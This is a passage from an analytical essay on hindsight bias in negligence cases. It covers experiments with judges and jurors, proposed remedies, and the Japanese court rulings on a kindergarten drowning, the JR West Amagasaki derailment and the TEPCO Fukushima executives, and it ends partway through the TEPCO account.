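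The same three researchers got a different result when they asked about police searches. An American judge often has to decide whether the police had probable cause, meaning enough reason to expect a search to turn up evidence of a crime. If the police apply for a warrant, the judge decides before the search. If they searched without one, a judge decides later whether the prosecution may use what they found. The legal standard is the same, but the judge who rules afterwards knows that the search succeeded. *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich, 2011) reports an experiment in which 900 state and federal judges ruled on such cases in foresight or in hindsight. Knowing the outcome did not shift their rulings. Strohmaier and colleagues cite a 2005 study by the same three researchers in which judges also managed to ignore what a search had found.

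The subject of police searches cannot be the whole explanation. In a 1989 experiment on jurors' decisions by Jonathan Casper and colleagues, cited in Sanchirico's *Finding Error* (2003), knowing whether a search had found incriminating evidence affected opinions of whether the search was proper. Judges seem to do something in these cases that lay people do not.

Practice may explain the difference. Judges regularly issue warrants, so they know what the evidence looks like before a search. They don't approve railway safety plans in advance, so they have no comparable experience to draw on in a negligence trial. Precedent may also help, because a judge can compare an informer's tip with tips that earlier courts found sufficient, without estimating a probability. Negligence law offers fewer such comparisons, especially for an accident that has never happened before.

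A judge deciding whether police had probable cause for a search can completely disregard what they found, because it is legally irrelevant to that ruling. In a negligence trial, however, the harm is part of the offence, and the court spends days hearing how people died.

No experiment has separated these explanations. Hastie and Viscusi found judges less affected than mock jurors, even in a case about an accident. A 2004 meta-analysis that Strohmaier and colleagues cite found no difference in hindsight bias between experts and non-experts across many fields. On balance, judicial training does not reliably protect a defendant accused of negligence from the bias. Judges do best where they can apply a fairly specific rule, which is a reason to give them such rules in negligence cases too.

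### A flash flood experiment for a Japanese court

A psychologist has used this research in a criminal trial in Japan. On 20 July 2012, kindergarten teachers took 31 children aged five and six to play in the Kamo River in Saijo, Ehime Prefecture. The river suddenly rose, and a five-year-old drowned. The prosecution of three staff members depended partly on whether the water had become cloudy beforehand, which might have warned them to get the children out.

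*Hindsight bias on turbidity judgment in water* (Yama, Akita and Kawasaki, 2017) reports an experiment in which university students looked at four photographs taken before a flood. They rated the muddiness of the water on a seven-point scale and estimated the probability of a flash flood. Students who knew that a flood with victims had followed rated the water as muddier and a flood as more likely than students who did not. Hindsight can therefore affect what people see in a photograph as well as what they conclude from it.

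The full study, *Hindsight bias in judgments of the predictability of flash floods* (Yama, Akita and Kawasaki, 2021), adds a second experiment, in which participants judged the river to be muddier if the researchers had told them that muddiness is connected with flooding. In a trial, an expert has to explain that connection before the judges can understand why the photographs matter, and the explanation may change how muddy the water looks to them. Hiroshi Yama carried out the work as part of his expert testimony, and his two co-authors worked at a law firm, so an independent replication would be valuable.

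According to Yama and colleagues, the judges took hindsight bias into account and decided that the defendants had no responsibility to predict the flood. The facts match a case that the Matsuyama District Court decided on 30 May 2016, but the court's published summary of its reasons does not mention hindsight bias. The court rejected the prosecution's claim that the water had been cloudy since about 3.10 p.m. because the main witness had given different accounts of when the water changed and whether it turned white or brown. A photograph taken at 3.16 p.m. also showed the stones on the riverbed more clearly than earlier photographs did.

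The court applied the ex ante standard carefully. Experts had calculated how rain in the mountains produced the surge, but the court noted that there was no evidence that anyone had done this before the accident. It held that an ordinary person in the teachers' position could not have foreseen, with any considerable probability, that the water would rise too fast to escape. The teachers therefore had no duty to cancel the swim.

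The court still convicted the head of the kindergarten. Anyone who looked into river safety could have learned from an online handbook that rain upstream may raise a river under a clear sky. Small children would struggle to get out in time, and about half of these children could not swim without floats. The court held that the danger had concrete grounds, beyond mere unease, and justified a modest precaution. A foundation lent out life jackets for the cost of postage. The court fined the head 500,000 yen but acquitted the two teachers because planning for such dangers was not part of their job.

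In *西条市加茂川園児3名死傷事件*, 古川 (Furukawa, 2016), who also objects to choosing the precaution before the danger, finds this division of foreseeability unsound. The child died in the sudden surge that the court considered unforeseeable. If the duty to provide life jackets rested on the danger of a slower rise, he argues, the death resulted from a different danger. He thinks the real fault was letting the children into the river without considering that the water might rise, and that when the water turned cloudy mattered little. A court can therefore correct for hindsight about one precise event and still convict, if it describes the danger more broadly and requires a less demanding precaution.

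Some courts would have excluded Yama's evidence. Stetson University's *I'm not a doctor but I'm here to help* (2025) discusses an American ruling, under Idaho's rules of evidence, that excluded an expert's explanation of hindsight bias in a negligence case against a hospital. The court reasoned that the average juror already knows that "hindsight is 20/20". The experiments give that reasoning little support. The judge in Kamin and Rachlinski's mock trial reminded participants of the same proverb, but the reminder did not reduce their bias.

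### Instructions and warnings

Telling people to ignore an outcome has mostly failed to remove the bias. In a 2006 experiment that Conklin reviews, mock jurors decided whether a patented invention had been obvious, and an instruction to avoid hindsight made no difference. He adds that an order to disregard something can make people rely on it more. Peters reports that small payments for correct answers did not help either.

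Warnings about the bias have worked slightly better. In 1977 Fischhoff told participants that people exaggerate how much they would have known and asked them to do everything they could to avoid this, but their bias did not fall significantly. Clarkson and colleagues (2002) tested two warnings on people judging an auditor. The first defined hindsight bias and said that jurors had shown it, which had no effect. The second worked, and it also explained that jurors know things the auditor could not have known and that using this knowledge would be unfair.

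In a 1998 mock trial, Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington also appealed to fairness, but through the defence lawyer. Of the participants who didn't know the outcome, 29% found negligence, compared with 57% of those who did. The second figure fell to 37% when the lawyer's closing speech asked jurors not to second-guess the defendants and accused the other side of wanting them to be "Monday-morning quarterbacks", an American term for people who explain after a game how it should have been played. The speech therefore removed 20 of the 28 percentage points that knowing the outcome had added. It may have helped jurors judge the risk as it had looked beforehand, or it may only have made them more reluctant to condemn, in which case it would also help defendants who really had been careless.

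Conklin suspected that most warnings come too late, after jurors have built a story around the outcome. He recruited 132 Americans online and gave half of them a warning before they read about a political rally that led to two killings or a prank that caused a heart attack. On average, participants who received no warning put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 56.0%, while those who were warned put it at 41.9%.

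Conklin calls the warning highly effective, but nobody in his experiment judged the cases without knowing about the injury. The true foresight figure could be 30%, which would mean much of the bias remained, or 50%, which would mean the warning overcorrected. The warning also told participants that people tend to overestimate, which could encourage them to give lower numbers. Timing cannot fully explain why Kamin and Rachlinski's warning was ineffective, because it came at the beginning of the trial as well as at the end.

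### Arguing for other outcomes

The most successful remedy, which psychologists call "consider the opposite", makes people think in detail about how events could have gone differently. Hal Arkes and colleagues tested it on neuropsychologists, who read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Some knew which diagnosis was correct. When the researchers asked participants to write down one piece of evidence for each diagnosis, the hindsight effect that remained was not statistically significant.

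Jordan Lowe and Philip Reckers tried a similar exercise in 1994 with potential jurors, who assessed an audit of a company that later went bankrupt. People who did not know about the bankruptcy gave the auditors an average rating of 4.91, and people who knew gave them 2.97. A third group knew about the bankruptcy but also estimated the chances of other outcomes, in which the company survived, and added an outcome of their own. Their average rating was 4.21.

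For experiments with a foresight group, the share of the effect that a remedy leaves in place is

share left = (result with remedy − foresight result) ÷ (hindsight result − foresight result)

| Experiment | Remedy | Foresight | Hindsight | Hindsight with remedy | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamin and Rachlinski: decisions against the city | Judge's warnings | 24% | 57% | 56% | 97% |
| Stallard and Worthington: findings of negligence | Defence lawyer's appeal | 29% | 57% | 37% | 29% |
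| Lowe and Reckers: rating of auditors | Considering other endings | 4.91 | 2.97 | 4.21 | 36% |
| Conklin: estimated likelihood of injury | Warning before the case | Not tested | 56.0% | 41.9% | Unknown |

The percentages in the last column are rough, since each comes from a single experiment with its own case and its own measure.

Thinking about alternative outcomes can also overcorrect the bias or strengthen it. Nario and Branscombe found in 1995 that explaining one alternative removed the bias, while explaining several made the real outcome seem less likely than it did to people who had not been told of it. Strohmaier and colleagues cite research in which people who struggled to imagine another outcome took the difficulty as a sign that the real one had been foreseeable. When investigators have explained a disaster in detail, a judge may well find it hard to describe convincingly how it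 might not have happened.

The evidence from judges is less encouraging than that from lay people. Conklin reports that in a 1997 experiment about auditors, asking practising state judges to consider alternative outcomes made no difference. Oeberst and Goeckenjan still regard the technique as one of the most effective available, but they knew of no test with judges in criminal negligence cases, and they ask how anyone could make sure that judges used it. They also argue that more careful thought is not enough, because hindsight bias results from effortful reasoning about causes. A conscientious judge who spends months working out why the accident happened may therefore strengthen the bias, and in their account only deliberate attention to other outcomes counteracts it.

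Defence lawyers can supply some of this attention by showing what else the company was worried about at the time, and which equally serious warnings came to nothing. Deliberation among several judges may also help. Peters cites experiments in which groups of three to five people showed slightly less bias than individuals. He also reports that people think more thoroughly when they have to justify a decision to others whose views they do not know. This may not apply to judges in a famous disaster case, who usually know well what the public thinks.

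### Withholding the outcome and splitting the trial

Keeping the outcome from the decision-maker would prevent hindsight bias, but Oeberst and Goeckenjan consider this impossible for German judges. Under the constitution, only the competent judge may limit the information in a case, and a court cannot convict anyone of causing harm without knowing what harm occurred. The second obstacle applies equally to professional negligence cases in Japan.

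Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest that courts could keep the outcome from expert witnesses. In a medical case, an expert would receive the patient's file as it stood when the doctor acted, and would say what the doctor should have done. The expert would then be in nearly the same position as the foresight group in an experiment, which judges a case without knowing the outcome. They concede that this would not work for a case everyone has heard of. For example, no court could find a tsunami expert who does not know what happened at Fukushima.

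Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed hiding the defendant's decision from jurors, rather than hiding that an accident happened. As Peters explains, they imagine a food factory that must decide whether to use a chemical on its waste. The chemical would make bacterial infections less likely but cancer more likely. Jurors would decide which option was better before learning which one the factory had chosen. This works only if either choice could have led to the lawsuit. If a company is accused of not building something, jurors can infer its choice from the accident.

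A less ambitious remedy is to split the trial. The jury first decides whether the defendant was at fault, and hears evidence about the extent of the injuries only if the answer is yes. Peters cites a 1963 study by Hans Zeisel and Thomas Callahan, which found that defendants won 56% of split trials but only 34% of ordinary ones. In a later simulation by Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens, which Peters also cites, plaintiffs won 87.5% of ordinary trials and 62.5% of split ones, although those who won split trials received more money.

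Neither result measures how much hindsight bias remained, because the comparison was between two kinds of trial and didn't include people who judged the risk without knowing the outcome. Jurors in a split trial still know that someone was hurt, and Conklin points out that they may see the plaintiff in a wheelchair. He describes the research on whether splitting trials reduces the bias as mixed. Splitting a trial mainly hides the severity of the harm, which no court could hide after a train crash or a nuclear accident.

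There is also a case against hiding outcomes even where it is possible. Wittlin (2016) argues in *Hindsight Evidence* that a bad outcome can be real evidence of a bad decision, and that courts should ask how much weight it deserves. According to Sanchirico, this reasoning is sound only if the defendant was in a position to know more about the danger than the court does, and is now unable or unwilling to reveal all of that information.

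The manager of the riverside depot can illustrate this. Suppose that one manager in ten in his position has received a private warning about the river. Where there is a warning, the yearly chance of a flood is 20%, and elsewhere it is 2%. If a flood occurs, the probability that this manager had a warning is

(0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.02 ÷ 0.038, or about 53%.

It is correct to infer from the flood that the probability that the accused had a warning is 53% rather than 10%. Sanchirico concludes that experiments may overstate the bias if participants could reasonably suspect that the decision-maker knew more than they were told. The argument is weaker in a large criminal investigation, where prosecutors can obtain the company's files and question its engineers. The disaster itself can add less information when this evidence gives a fuller picture of what the accused knew.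 A 53% chance that he had a warning would also be far from proof beyond reasonable doubt.

### Judging by rules that existed before the accident

Since no procedure reliably removes the bias, some lawyers think courts should avoid estimating past probabilities. *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight* (Rachlinski, 1998) developed this approach most fully. As Peters summarises it, a court should look for a standard set before the accident, such as the normal practice of an industry, and ask whether the defendant met it. The court then has to establish what the defendant did, which hindsight affects less than a judgment about risk. American courts long judged doctors this way, though Peters says they are gradually giving it up.

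Outside the professions, American law usually treats custom as evidence but does not let it decide the case. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, Judge Learned Hand warned that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Rachlinski accepts that customs can be too lax, because the people at risk may know too little about the danger, or have too little bargaining power, to demand better protection. But he thinks courts miss opportunities to rely on sound customs.

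In the Matsuyama case, the defence argued that other kindergartens did not put life jackets on children playing in rivers. The court answered that when a danger is known but not very probable, other people's failure to take precautions does not release someone who is responsible for others' safety, even if many people take none. This objection to relying on custom is especially strong for rare catastrophes, because an industry can neglect a risk for decades without an accident, and its custom may then reflect luck more than sound judgment.

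Safety regulation is another possible benchmark, and the law and economics scholars Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended relying on it more. A regulator sets a rule in advance for every company, with no particular victim in mind, and compliance is easier to check than foreseeability. But a regulator also judges risk before any accident, so it can be complacent, which Kamin and Rachlinski call foresight bias. It may also know less than the company does. If a company receives a new warning that the regulator has not considered, the court must still judge how serious the warning looked at the time, even if the company complied with the old rule. These weaknesses matter for the judgments in the JR West and TEPCO trials, because the courts also used industry practice and regulation as benchmarks.

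Company law goes further in protecting decision-makers. Under the American business judgment rule, courts limit directors' liability for decisions that turn out badly, partly because a reasonable decision can look like "a wild hunch" years later. Arkes and the law professor Cindy Schipani considered a similar good-faith standard for doctors but rejected it in favor of split trials. The rule is harder to justify for physical safety, because passengers and patients cannot spread their risk as shareholders do when they invest in many companies and accept that some will fail.

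Rachlinski also favours excluding evidence of safety improvements the defendant made after the accident. A new sea wall or brake shows what was technically possible, but it makes the earlier lack of one look like an obvious mistake. Korobkin and Ulen would extend strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless. This avoids the question of foreseeability, but it suits compensation better than criminal punishment, which is supposed to depend on personal fault.

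### Peters's caution about reform

Peters advised lawmakers in 1999 not to adopt such substitutes too quickly. He was writing about American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Deferring to custom or regulation would significantly favour defendants, and he was not convinced that the system treated them unfairly overall. Many jurors suspect that plaintiffs are looking for easy money. In one study of malpractice trials, doctors won 58% of the cases that their own insurer's consultants had classified as indefensible.

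Other psychological effects can help defendants. People tend to blame a badly injured victim to reassure themselves that the same thing could not happen to them. In one experiment, this more than offset hindsight bias. People also underestimate the chance that something will go wrong in a system with many parts, so they may judge the defendant's conduct less risky than it was.

Most injured people never sue. A California study found that only one in ten patients injured by negligence made a claim. Careless doctors and hospitals therefore pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause, and Peters suggests that hindsight bias may partly offset this by increasing the cost of the claims that reach court. He draws on the economic theory of the second best, under which removing one distortion can make matters worse if an opposing distortion remains. He would first test changes that favour neither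 side, such as splitting trials, requiring unanimous verdicts and explaining the burden of proof at the start.

Part of this argument also applies to criminal cases. Japanese prosecutors bring few weak cases, so many careless managers probably never face trial, and a reform that made convictions still rarer could weaken deterrence further. But Peters is concerned with the average effect of a compensation system. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular person is guilty, and the fact that others escaped prosecution does not justify convicting an executive who could not have foreseen a disaster.

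## The JR West decision: one dangerous curve among two thousand

On 12 June 2017 the Supreme Court of Japan upheld the acquittal of the three former JR West presidents. Without mentioning hindsight, the judges set out what the law required before the crash, what other railways did and what people inside JR West knew. They asked whether a president could have picked out this curve on that basis.

### The curve and the charge

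In 1996 JR West rebuilt the tracks outside Amagasaki Station so that trains on the Fukuchiyama Line could run through to a new line. The work tightened one curve from a radius of 600 metres to 304, and the speed limit there fell from 95 km/h to 70. Trains could still run at up to 120 km/h on the straight before it. A rush-hour train would overturn on the new curve at about 105 to 110 km/h. On 25 April 2005 the driver failed to brake in time and entered the curve at about 115 km/h.

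The curve had no automatic train stop. Japanese railways first installed these devices nationwide after a fatal accident in 1962, to halt trains that ran past a stop signal. A version that could also check a train's speed came into use in 1987, and JR West was installing it one line at a time. The company approved the work on the Fukuchiyama Line in September 2003, and the device went into service there in June 2005, two months after the crash.

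The three presidents led the company in turn between 1992 and 2006, so the charge alleged that each should have acted at a different time. The first should have ordered the device when the curve was built, and the second when he took office in April 1997. The third had approved the installation plan for the whole line and was accused of not putting this curve first. That last allegation is especially open to hindsight bias, because nobody in 2003 could have known that two months would matter.

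### How the court reconstructed the position before the crash

The Supreme Court first noted that the law had not required railways to fit the device on curves or to give it a speed check. Only three of the JR companies, including JR West, and 13 of 113 private railways had voluntarily fitted it on some curves. They used different rules to choose the curves, and their choices did not reliably match the danger of overturning.

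After the crash, the transport ministry introduced a common measure, an overturning index that estimates the fraction of the load on a train's inner wheels that is lost in a curve. At 1, those wheels carry no load and the train starts to tip over. The ministry required the device wherever the index reached 0.9. This curve was above that threshold, but no railway in Japan had used the index before 2005 to choose which curves should get the device, so the court did not count the index among the things the presidents could have known.

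The judges noted that JR West left decisions about the device to the head of its railway headquarters, and that its presidents seldom saw information about individual curves. There was no sign that anyone in the company thought this curve more dangerous than others. JR West also had more than 2,000 curves with a radius of 300 metres or less, all tighter than this one. The court concluded that the presidents could not have recognised this curve as especially dangerous, and therefore had no duty to order the device for it.

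Most of these steps rest on regulations, installation records and company rules that existed before the crash, the kind of benchmark that Rachlinski recommended. Evidence of what employees believed is weaker, since they had good reason to say afterwards that they had noticed nothing. But the two sides largely agreed about what employees had believed. In an earlier trial over the same crash, the prosecutors themselves argued that nobody at JR West had considered whether the curve needed the device.

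### Why the presidents had to foresee danger at this curve

The designated attorneys tried to avoid the problem of the 2,000 other curves by arguing that it was enough for the presidents to know that a train will derail if its driver goes far too fast. The Supreme Court held that such general knowledge could not create the duty alleged in the charge when no law required the device on curves and most railways had not installed it there.

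Justice Onuki (小貫芳信) explained the reasoning in a separate opinion. Any driver may one day fail to brake for a curve. If knowing this created a duty to fit the device, the duty would cover a great many curves at once, and he thought it excessive to impose that on a railway through the criminal law. The prosecution avoided this problem by alleging a duty for one curve only, but it then had to show that the presidents could tell that curve from the rest.

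Onuki went through the facts that were supposed to have alerted the presidents: the curve had become tighter, JR West had been fitting the device on curves below 450 metres, trains had derailed on other companies' curves, and the new timetable had more rapid trains. In his view a president could have known all of this and still not have seen that this curve needed the device more than 2,000 tighter ones did. He also saw no sign that the presidents had known of the danger and put off fitting the device, or had avoided finding out.

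The attorneys had taken their argument from cases about hotel fires. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of the Hotel New Japan because he could easily foresee that guests might die once a fire broke out, but he did not have to foresee where it would start. Onuki distinguished these cases on the ground that fire law already required precautions that the defendants knew were missing.

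岡部 (Okabe, 2018), in *福知山線列車脱線転覆事故最高裁決定*, points to a ruling that fits this distinction less well. In a 1990 decision on the Sennichi department store building fire, the Supreme Court held that there was a duty to take every possible measure against the spread of fire, whether or not a regulation required it. Okabe thinks the number of places involved is a better explanation, since a hotel manager has one building to protect, while JR West had thousands of curves. He illustrates this by measuring foreseeability and precaution in points, where 20 points of foreseeability can justify 20 points of precaution but not 60. On his reading, JR West had already taken its 20 points of precaution by installing the device line by line.

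Some scholars think the decision rejected the unease theory, under which a vague sense of danger can be enough for negligence. Okabe thinks it applied the theory correctly, by requiring no more precaution than a vague danger could justify. His reading leaves room for a conviction where the danger is vague and the precaution is modest, but it includes no method for deciding how much weight a precaution should carry. Fitting the device on this one curve was cheap. According to a Japan Times editorial, the court that acquitted the presidents at first instance in 2013 called it technically and financially easy. The duty was excessive because of either the cost of fitting the device on every similar curve or the work of identifying the right one.

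### The earlier acquittal of Masao Yamazaki

Public prosecutors had themselves charged one JR West executive, Masao Yamazaki. He was head of the railway headquarters, the post to which the presidents left these decisions, from June 1996 to June 1998, and the new curve opened during that time. The prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the Kobe District Court (2012) acquitted him, and they did not appeal.

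His acquittal is better evidence than the presidents' acquittals that judges can set aside a known outcome, because public prosecutors had judged his case strong enough to bring. It also shows that the presidents' distance from the details was not the deciding factor, since the man responsible for those details was acquitted too.

The Kobe court came close to describing the problem of hindsight. It said that, viewed after the accident, JR West's analysis of overturning had fallen below what people expect of a leading railway. The company had fitted the device on 65 curves by the time Yamazaki left, and the ministry's first test after the crash showed no danger of overturning on any of them. But the judges held that this was an evaluation after the event, while the charge concerned what Yamazaki should have done between 1996 and 1998.

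The warning that looks worst for Yamazaki in retrospect was an accident on 4 December 1996, 17 days before the curve opened. A freight train in Hokkaido overturned on a 300-metre curve at about 118 km/h, nearly twice the limit. Three weeks later Yamazaki attended a meeting whose papers listed this as an accident that the device could have prevented, but did not discuss where to fit it. The court pointed out that the freight driver had been drowsy and that his train had gathered speed down a long slope, whereas the approach to the Amagasaki curve was flat. No railway in Japan, including the company that owned the track, responded to the accident by fitting the device on more curves.

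The danger at Amagasaki also grew after Yamazaki had left. The 1997 timetable had enough slack that rapid trains needed to reach only about 100 km/h before the curve. At that speed, a train that failed to brake would probably have stayed upright. Later timetables removed the slack, and by the time of the crash it was not unusual for drivers to approach the curve at close to 120 km/h.

The prosecutors also complained of hindsight. They argued that citing the low risk on the curves JR West had equipped was *kekkaron*, an argument from results, because the company had never calculated that risk when it chose those curves. The court replied that this worked against the prosecution, because if JR West had installed the device without calculating the danger, Yamazaki could not have learned from its installation programme that this curve was dangerous.

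According to Okabe's summary, concrete foreseeability was the main issue in the presidents' trial in Kobe, decided in 2013, and their appeal in Osaka, decided in 2015. The summary does not mention any discussion of hindsight.

### Two thousand curves or four

How hard the curve was to find depends on which other curves a judge compares it with. The two courts' figures allow several comparisons.

| Group of JR West curves | Number |
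|---|---|
| All curves with a speed limit | 7,749 |
| Curves with a radius of 300 metres or less | More than 2,000 |
| Curves of 304 metres or less on main lines between stations, in the Osaka branch | 80 |
| Curves without the device where the speed limit dropped by 50 km/h or more | 4 |

The Amagasaki curve was one of the last four. JR West could have counted all these groups before the crash, and a list of four would have made the curve easy to find. But that list may seem attractive because of hindsight. Someone who knows that a train failed to slow from about 120 km/h to 70 will naturally start by looking for large drops in the speed limit.

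At Yamazaki's trial, the prosecutors relied on the drop in speed required at the curve. The Kobe court considered a similar rule at JR Central, a neighbouring railway that fitted the device where trains had to slow by 40 km/h or more for a curve. Five curves met that rule, and a train entering any of them at its normal running speed would not have been in danger of overturning. A large drop in speed was therefore a poor guide to the danger.

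Even so, JR Central had thought of the rule without a disaster to prompt it. Its first devices of this kind went into service in February 1998, four months before Yamazaki left, so he had little chance to learn from them, but the second and third presidents had several years to do so. The Supreme Court noted only that railways' criteria varied, which does not adequately address the later period.

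An engineer had also published a formula for the overturning index in 1972, and JR West could have used it to rank its curves. The Amagasaki curve scored 1.33 in the ministry's first test. Of the JR West curves whose scores the Kobe court had, only two scored higher.

A calculation before the crash might still have given the wrong answer. On the day of the accident, JR West announced that the train would have overturned at 133 km/h. The company had left out the train's vibration and the softness of its springs, and had assumed empty carriages. An engineer who got the same figure in 1997 would have concluded that a train could enter the curve at 120 km/h without tipping over. JR West may not have been impartial, since a high figure suggested that speed alone was not to blame. But its mistake shows that someone could use the formula and still underestimate the danger.

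### A small risk repeated on many curves

An invented example shows what can get lost when a court looks at one curve. Suppose that each of 2,000 curves has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a derailment in any year, and that the curves are independent of each other. The chance that a particular curve has a derailment within 30 years is about 0.03%. The chance of at least one derailment somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^(2,000 × 30) ≈ 45%

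A president with these figures could safely say that no train would derail at the Amagasaki curve in his lifetime, but not that none would derail anywhere on his railway.

He could not have learned much from a good safety record. Between its founding in 1987 and March 2005, JR West had 55 derailments, none of them on a curve. Under the invented risk, there would be about a 70% chance of no derailment on any of the 2,000 curves in 18 years. The record is just as compatible with a much smaller risk. At 1 in a million per curve per year, the 30-year chance of a derailment falls from 45% to about 6%.

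Real curves also differ in danger. After the crash, JR West newly equipped 24 curves because the ministry's first test showed that trains could overturn there, and a stricter test later found dozens more. If 25 curves carry all of the risk in the example, each has a 1 in 1,250 chance of a derailment per year, and the railway's chance of at least one derailment over 30 years is still about 45%.

The cost of prevention, however, depends heavily on how many curves are equipped. The Kobe court put the price of the device on the Amagasaki curve alone at 0.8 to 1.2 million yen. At a million yen each, equipping 2,000 curves would cost about 2 billion yen, and equipping 25 would cost 25 million. These sums exclude maintenance and the equipment on the trains, but the ratio between them shows why it matters so much whether anyone could have identified the dangerous curves.

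Requiring foresight about a specific curve therefore does correct for hindsight about the location, since before the crash this curve was one of two thousand. But the requirement leaves out the total risk across all the curves, which an executive might have foreseen without being able to name a dangerous one. Onuki answers that the law could not demand the device on all of them at once. A president could also have told his engineers to find out which curves were dangerous, which would have cost far less.

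The charge against the presidents did not allege a duty to order such a survey. Yamazaki's prosecutors argued in closing that he should have recognised the danger, but the court treated this as their opinion because they had not tied it to any concrete fact. A charge based on the failure to order a survey would have required proof that the survey would have identified this curve in time, and the estimate of 133 km/h would have been a serious obstacle to proving that.

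### Does the law reward companies that do not look?

船山 (Funayama, 2012), in *脱線転覆事故における安全対策責任者の過失*, argues that a head of safety must have his staff look for dangerous places, so he cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody told him of one. He thinks a railway manager should act like a driver caught in the rain, who slows down and turns on the headlights without first imagining a particular accident.

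This is a good argument for a survey. But Funayama also thinks that a small radius was enough to mark a curve as dangerous, and the figures don't support this. Before the crash, JR West had equipped 24 curves at least as tight as this one. The ministry's first test found a danger of overturning on three of them.

Funayama warns against judging earlier decisions by the regret people felt after the March 2011 disaster. Yet he also faults the Kobe judges for ignoring the country's new concern with safety after that disaster. A court that took this concern into account would be judging decisions from the 1990s by the mood of 2012.

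前田 (Maeda) takes seriously the complaint that a company does better at trial the less it investigates. He imagines a nuclear operator whose executives say they never simulated an accident caused by an earthquake or tsunami, or never set up a department to collect warnings. If such an accident killed people, he thinks a court could well convict the executives of negligence, and that railways differ only in degree. (TEPCO's executives were in a different position because their company had received a tsunami calculation.) But Maeda does not think this reasoning would have justified convicting the JR West presidents. A court must still find enough foreseeability to support the particular duty, judged by what an ordinary transport operator would have recognised from past accidents.

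His answer works against a company that investigates less than its competitors, but it does little when nobody in the industry investigates. In the first test after the crash, JR East reported 63 curves that needed the device because trains might overturn, JR Kyushu 39 and JR Shikoku 33. Either the danger was hard to see or the whole industry had failed to look, and a standard based on ordinary operators gives no way to tell which. Onuki's remark that the presidents had not avoided finding out suggests that deliberate ignorance might be treated differently, but it gives a merely incurious manager no reason to investigate.

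Fujiki, who developed the unease theory, went further and proposed that a court first decide whether the company as a whole had fallen short, then divide the responsibility among individuals, with more for those at the top. According to Maeda, the prevailing view separates a company's social responsibility from anyone's criminal guilt. The Kobe court took that view too. It accepted that people could blame Yamazaki for a lack of vision, but held that JR West's duties as a railway did not lower the degree of foreseeability needed to convict him.

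Almost sixteen years after the crash, in a document translated into Chinese as *朝向未來實現鐵路安全之路*, JR West called it an organisational accident and asked why it had not been able to fit the device on that curve sooner. A criminal court could not try the company on that question because, as Funayama notes, Japan's Penal Code has no provision for punishing companies.

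## The TEPCO criminal judgments: a court that names hindsight bias and tries to exclude it

Unlike the JR West presidents, who could say that nobody had told them about the curve, the three TEPCO executives had heard about the tsunami risk. In 2008 and 2009 staff told two of them that a wave of 15.7 metres might reach a plant whose main buildings stood at 10 metres, and the third heard a colleague mention a wave of about 14 metres. The courts had to decide how seriously the executives should have taken these warnings, which in hindsight look like predictions.

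The designated attorneys asked for five years in prison for each man, according to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023). The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019. The Tokyo High Court dismissed the attorneys' appeal on 18 January 2023, and its judges named hindsight bias and said they were excluding it. The Supreme Court of Japan ended the case on 5 March 2025. By then the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, had died, so the final acquittal covers only Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, as Newsday reported.

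### What the executives had heard by March 2011

Two expert bodies took conflicting positions in 2002. In February a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for calculating the highest tsunami to be expected at a nuclear plant. Engineers take the fault that best explains a past tsunami, vary its depth, angle and other features within reasonable limits, and use the version that produces the highest water at the plant. The committee marked such faults along the Japan Trench off Sanriku in the north and Boso in the south, but none off Fukushima, where it had no record of a tsunami from the trench in 400 years. TEPCO used this method to calculate a maximum height of 5.7 metres.

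In July a government body, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, published the Long-Term Evaluation, which concerned tsunami earthquakes. These shake the ground only weakly but raise large waves. The Headquarters treated a strip of the trench about 800 km long and 70 km wide as one region. Three such earthquakes had struck there, in 1611, 1677 and 1896, and it put the chance of another within 30 years at about 20%. Nobody knew of one off Fukushima, but the Headquarters' experts reasoned that three cases were too few to prove that these earthquakes occurred only off Sanriku, and that one might occur anywhere along a plate boundary with the same structure.

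In March 2003 the Headquarters graded the reliability of its findings from A to D. It gave the expected size of the earthquake an A, but gave the region and the probability a C ("somewhat low"), because there were few data and nobody could say where in the region the next earthquake would strike.

Other experts were divided. In 2004 the engineers' committee asked its members and other specialists to divide a weight of 1 between two views: that tsunami earthquakes occur only where they have occurred in recorded history, or that they can occur anywhere along the trench. Five seismologists gave the second view an average of 0.62, but the average across all respondents was 0.41. In a 2009 survey, 11 experts gave 0.65 to the view that such earthquakes could occur anywhere along the trench, though about half of that weight went to a version in which those in the south would be weaker.

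The question became urgent after regulators revised their earthquake guidelines in 2006 and asked operators to check existing reactors against them. These guidelines covered tsunamis that were extremely rare but reasonable to assume. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers to insist on the Long-Term Evaluation, so they asked an affiliated company to work out its implications for Fukushima Daiichi. The affiliate modelled the fault of the 1896 earthquake as if it lay off Fukushima, and in March 2008 it reported a wave of 15.707 metres at the southern side of the site. In April it added that if TEPCO enclosed the site with a vertical wall, water would pile up against the wall to almost 20 metres.

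On 10 June 2008 the engineers took these results to Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. They told him that the Long-Term Evaluation was unreliable and gave no clear grounds for its view, but that they saw no way to avoid using it because experts involved in the safety review wanted it included. They also gave him the seismologists' average of about 0.6. Muto asked for more detail and told them to study countermeasures.

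They met again on 31 July. The engineers said an offshore breakwater would cost tens of billions of yen, take at least four years and lower the water at the seaward pumps by only one or two metres. Muto decided that a power company should not settle the scientific question alone. TEPCO would ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study it and would build whatever the result required. Meanwhile, TEPCO would complete its safety check with the old method. Muto had his staff put this plan to outside experts. Some had comments, but none objected in the end.

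Muto told Takekuro about the plan in August. In spring 2009 a manager gave Takekuro the 15.7-metre figure and the low grade. Katsumata knew the least of the three: at a meeting on 11 February 2009 he heard the same manager say that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres might come, but nobody explained to him why they thought so.

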